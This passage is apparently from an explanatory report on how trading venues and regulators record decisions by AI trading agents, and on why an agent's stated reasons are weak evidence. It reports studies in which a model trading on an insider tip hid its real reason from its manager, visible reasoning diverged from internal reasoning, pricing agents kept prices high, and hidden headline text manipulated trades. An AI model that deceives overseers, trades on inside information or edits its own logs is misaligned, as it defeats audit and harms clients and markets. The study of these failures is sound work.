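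If a broker's built-in agent trades without approval and the service counts as portfolio management, the agent's code belongs in the first field. If the client approves each order, the field stays empty because the decision is the client's. It also stays empty when an outside agent trades alone, because nobody within the firm made the decision. A regulator who sees an empty field therefore can't tell whether the client typed the order, approved a draft or left the trade to an outside agent.

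RTS 22 has separate fields for someone outside the firm who makes decisions for the client, such as a lawyer with a power of attorney. These fields require a person's or organisation's identity code, so an AI agent can't appear there under its own name. The AI company could appear there if regulators decided it was managing the client's portfolio.

MiFID II also requires trading venues to have their members flag orders generated by algorithmic trading. On ESMA's reading, these could include an order that an AI agent drafted and a client approved. But the flag would be the same for an agent as for a simple program that splits large orders, and it wouldn't record the client's approval.

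India's rules are similar. Under SEBI's 2025 framework, algorithmic orders carry an identifier that lets the exchange trace them to a registered algorithm, but it doesn't show whether anyone approved the order. Most retail agents trade too slowly to need their own registration, so their orders would carry a generic identifier at most.

### The survey of trading agents' records

In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues ask whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision by a trading agent from records alone. They call the ability to do this "observability" and list ten kinds of evidence that contribute to it. The list includes most of the items in the sample record, as well as messages between agents, changes in an agent's memory, and the results of running the same decision again.

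One paper found that none of the studies it classified kept all five items it considers essential: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the model version and settings, a link from each order to the intent behind it, and any human intervention. The most complete study kept three. Researchers most often saved reasoning and inputs, which are easy to capture. They rarely recorded who approved an order, and they rarely checked the agent's records against a broker's.

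One person classified the studies, often from summaries, and the survey treats the results as provisional. It also covers published research, so brokers may keep better logs than those in the studies. But they have no common standard to follow. Ren and colleagues compared eleven sets of rules and guidance from the US, the UK, the EU, Canada and international bodies, and concluded that "No text prescribes a record format for agents". FINRA suggests keeping prompts, outputs and model versions, but leaves the details to each firm.

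Some systems are designed to produce a record of permission. In one system the survey describes, by Gong and two colleagues (2026), the agent can only propose a trade. Separate software checks the client's identity, the mandate and any approvals, then issues a single-use token for that exact trade. In a test, this design blocked all 36 unauthorised actions and allowed all eight valid ones. An agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36, and one with no protection accepted them all. The test was small, but it illustrates why the software that grants permission should also write the record. An agent that can edit its own log could change the evidence.

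### Why an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

An agent's explanation of why it made a trade cannot reliably fill a gap in the records. A language model produces the explanation as it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the process behind the trade. "Selling 56 shares brings the holding to 10%" sounds reasonable but omits the choice to ignore the cash, which caused the error.

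Ren and colleagues review several recent tests of whether models' accounts of their own decisions are reliable. AlMarri and colleagues (2025) had models classify financial cases and explain which inputs mattered, but the explanations didn't match a separate statistical measure of each input's effect on the answer. In the first season of Alpha Arena in 2025, each trade came with a written justification and a confidence score. The scores didn't track performance, and in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

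In an older experiment, Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-4 an insider tip while it was acting as a trader under pressure. The model used the tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason for the trade from its manager, so an auditor who relied on its report would have recorded a lawful trade.

Faithfully stated reasoning doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In Lee and Park's (2026) study of AI agents that set prices in competition with each other, the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level.

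These experiments used different tasks and models from today's retail agents, so they don't show how often a broker's client would get a false explanation. Stated reasons are still worth keeping because a reviewer can use them to decide what to check. If an agent says it bought a share because profits had doubled, the reviewer can look for that figure in the data the agent received.

Records of inputs and actions are stronger because other systems create them. If a record shows that the broker's server sent the agent a price of $200 at 10:02, the reviewer can compare that price with the exchange's own data. These records have to be exact. In an experiment by Rizvani and colleagues (2026), hidden text and look-alike letters in one day's headlines cut trading systems' annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points. A log that stored only cleaned-up headlines would leave out the altered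 text that caused the drop.

But a record of inputs shows only what the agent could have used. To find out whether a headline caused a purchase, the reviewer has to repeat the decision many times with and without it, as in the earlier test with company earnings. Khatchadourian (2026) reran agents on identical financial tasks more than 4,700 times and found that the most advanced models repeated themselves only 50% to 96% of the time. If an agent repeats itself 80% of the time, one rerun in five will differ even though nothing has changed.

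Suppose the reviewer runs the decision 20 times each way, and the agent buys 16 times with the headline and three times without it. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large gap, so the headline almost certainly influenced the decision. This test requires the saved inputs and the same version of the model, which the AI company may have withdrawn by then.

The reviewer may also need to look at records from before the day of the trade. In a fictional case that Ren and colleagues use, an agent reads a false headline about Nvidia on the first day and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on the third and fifth days. A log of the fifth day alone would contain the purchase and the belief, but not the headline. With a record of what entered the agent's memory and which orders drew on it, a reviewer could trace both purchases to the headline and leave alone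 an unrelated bond trade on the fourth day.
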